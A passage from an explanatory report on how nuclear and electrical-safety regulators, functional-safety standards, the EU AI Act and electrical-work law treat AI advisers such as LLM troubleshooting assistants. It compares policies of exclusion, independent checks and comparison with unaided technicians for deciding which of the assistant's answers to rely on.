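Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) ran a similar exercise on real proposals. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with British rules. This gives only limited support for AI advisers. ONR stresses that the findings, from more than 20 people in ten organisations, are not a formal regulatory position. The proposals also used only narrow models that each perform one task on images, and ONR notes that a person can check such a model's result more easily than that of a general-purpose generative AI.

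In one proposal, AI would sort X-ray images of welds into "cleared" and "defective". A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard of a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95% confidence. Under the zero-failure rule, detecting 29 out of 29 defects would meet it. Nobody would look again at most cleared welds, as with a terminal box declared dead. The proposal is defensible only because the plant has other layers of protection against a leak.

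ONR also commissioned *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) from the safety consultancy Adelard. The study concludes that an AI component can't currently match the reliability of conventional software. Developers can't specify the right output for every input. A small change in the input may change the output abruptly, so a tester can't assume that a case between two passed tests would also pass. Retraining a model to correct one error can introduce others.

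Adelard doesn't rule out AI in plants. British law requires operators to reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable, and an AI that removes more risk than it adds could meet that duty if the remaining risk is tolerable. The safety argument then has to cover the whole system, including the people. Adelard warns that companies may adopt AI partly so they can employ less skilled operators, who would be less able to notice its mistakes. It also says a "human in the loop" can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

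The study distinguishes information from advice. Operators can usually verify information elsewhere, but to check advice they need to understand the reasons for it. Adelard expects a tool that only retrieves documents to be fairly easy to justify, and one that summarises them to be much harder. NIVA writes answers from the passages it retrieves, so it is one of the harder cases.

In ONR's earlier trial of this kind, the group found that it would be difficult or even impossible to determine an AI system's overall uncertainty precisely, according to the trade magazine Operations Engineer. It would also be hard to establish how far the AI's answers err on the side of caution. An operator could still use the AI's best estimate in daily work, but that estimate might not help the safety case.

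In June 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began assessing whether its existing rules suit AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC's guides on safety-related software were judged adequate, though they may need supplements. One of the gaps concerned LLM "digital advisors" for radiation safety. The guides imply that only certified professionals may carry out certain tasks, which leaves unclear whether an advisor may effectively make the professional's decision. The NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical considerations at a public workshop in September 2026, a month after NIVA's launch.

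International texts are more general. ONR describes the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* as a broad introduction, and in April 2026 the IAEA was still preparing a document on safety and security. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly called for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI (Kraev, *Nuclear Regulators Call For ‘Right Balance Of Trust’ With Human Operators*, 2024), but that phrase is too general to help a technician decide which answers to check.

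### Failure targets, and advisers that have none

Functional-safety standards are more exact. The main one, IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic systems that protect people, such as a trip that stops a turbine before it overspeeds. Engineers work out how much the protection must reduce the risk. If a dangerous overspeed would otherwise happen once a year, and the plant can tolerate one in 1,000 years, the trip may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The standard groups these targets into four safety integrity levels. The last column applies the zero-failure rule to the weakest end of each level.

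| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Error-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The 1 in 100,000 required in the terminal-box example is at the strict end of level 4. A clean test record wouldn't be enough to meet the standard, because IEC 61508 also requires developers to control how they specify, write and review the software. An LLM's behaviour comes from training data, so its developer can't trace each answer back to a requirement. The standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

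An advisory LLM may have no failure-rate target. A protective function consists of a sensor, some logic and a device that acts, such as a breaker. The assistant at the pumping station is none of these, and if the plant's safety case doesn't rely on it, nobody has to set a target for it. It could still persuade a technician to reset the breaker, raise a trip setting or skip a test.

Under IEC 61508, a person can be part of a safety system, for instance by acting on information from a programmable device. If a plant relies on a technician to prevent harm by following the assistant's answer, there is a strong argument that the assistant needs a target too. But if the plant introduced the assistant only to speed up repairs, its effect on safety may go unreviewed.

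A newer document, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), addresses this gap by classifying AI according to its role. One category covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, which describes a troubleshooting assistant well. But this document and IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023), which covers AI in nuclear control and electrical systems, are technical reports, which inform engineers without setting requirements. A plant could still use the category to consider what would happen if a technician followed the most harmful answer the assistant might plausibly give.

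### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but how it treats advisory AI depends on what the supplier designed it for. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if the supplier intends it as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text describes safety components in infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example.

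A tool that only finds manuals for a water company would probably not qualify as high-risk. The Act also exempts some listed uses that don't materially influence a decision, such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. A tool sold to tell technicians whether a circuit is safe to touch is much more likely to count as a safety component, because its failure would endanger them. Fault-ranking tools fall between the two, and suppliers can reasonably disagree about how to classify them. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because a technician asks it about a breaker, but a company that repurposes one as a safety component can take on the legal duties of a supplier.

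Those duties include risk management, record-keeping, declared accuracy and human oversight that makes users aware of automation bias. The Act sets no maximum error rate for a diagnosis. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until then, a European plant that wants this information about an AI adviser will usually have to ask for it in the contract.

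### Electrical law already requires the test

General electrical-safety law already bars a technician from relying on an AI assistant's word that the terminal box is dead. The US rule requires a qualified person to test the parts, however confident an adviser is. Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 forbid work on or dangerously near a live conductor unless it is unreasonable for the conductor to be dead, it is reasonable for the person to work there while it is live, and the person takes suitable precautions. A technician who opens the box because an assistant called it dead could meet none of these conditions.

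A person charged under this regulation can argue in defence that they took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. Relying on an AI's assurance would be a weak defence when official guidance tells everyone to prove the circuit dead. The regulations also require workers to have the technical knowledge needed to avoid danger, or suitable supervision. An employer who sent an untrained person with a chatbot would struggle to show either.

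The European standard EN 50110-1 sets out much the same isolation procedure as HSE does. It also calls for earthing and short-circuiting the conductors where required, and for guarding against nearby live parts. An AI assistant can help someone prepare, for instance by listing the supplies shown on the drawings, but it can't carry out any of the steps.

### Exclude, check or compare

The law leaves room for disagreement about other decisions, such as whether to reset a tripped breaker. The US rule may allow an immediate reset after an overload, but it requires an examination first after a fault. A technician might ask the assistant which of the two caused the trip.

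A policy of exclusion, the option closest to the nine agencies' sentence, would let the assistant find the manual's page on the breaker's flag but not classify the trip. The best argument for it is that nobody can test an open-ended adviser well enough to rule out rare, lethal errors, and people in experiments often fail to catch wrong advice. Declining to answer does little harm if the technician can read the breaker's stored record or call an engineer. But it is hard to define what the policy should exclude, because an assistant that ranks "overload" first among the possible causes has almost the same effect as one that declares it. A strict ban might also lead technicians to use their own phones to ask a chatbot that has none of the station's records.

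Under a policy of independent checks, the assistant could answer "overload", but nobody could reset the breaker until the breaker's record of the current, or another measurement, had confirmed the overload. The Nuclear Energy Agency's panel favours this approach, and ONR's examples depend on it. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. The plant gains the LLM's broad knowledge, while the safety claim rests on a check whose error rate the plant can measure. But someone has to provide a check for every claim that could hurt people if wrong, each check has to use different evidence from the assistant's, and technicians have to keep doing the checks even after months of good answers.

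The third policy is to compare the assistant with unaided people. Technicians also misread flags and forget second supplies, so rejecting a tool that would prevent more of these mistakes than it causes could lead to deaths. ONR expects operators to compare the risks of AI with those of the alternatives, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's participants suggested using what the industry knows about human decisions to set expectations for AI. The comparison doesn't always favour AI. In one of ONR's examples, staff who sort nuclear waste by hand and check it with radiation detectors put nothing in the wrong category, while the AI currently detects about 80% of the items it should.

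A fair trial would compare technicians who have the assistant with technicians who don't, because the assistant's own score doesn't measure how people respond to it. Suppose the assistant raises the share of correct first diagnoses from 70% to 80%. A trial with the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level) would need about 290 jobs in each group, which a large utility could manage. Suppose the assistant also halves dangerous isolation mistakes, from 1 in 2,000 jobs to 1 in 4,000. Detecting that would take about 94,000 jobs in each group, and the smaller trial could miss an equally large increase in such mistakes. A plant that accepts the assistant for fault ranking after a 580-job trial would therefore still need the voltage test on every job.
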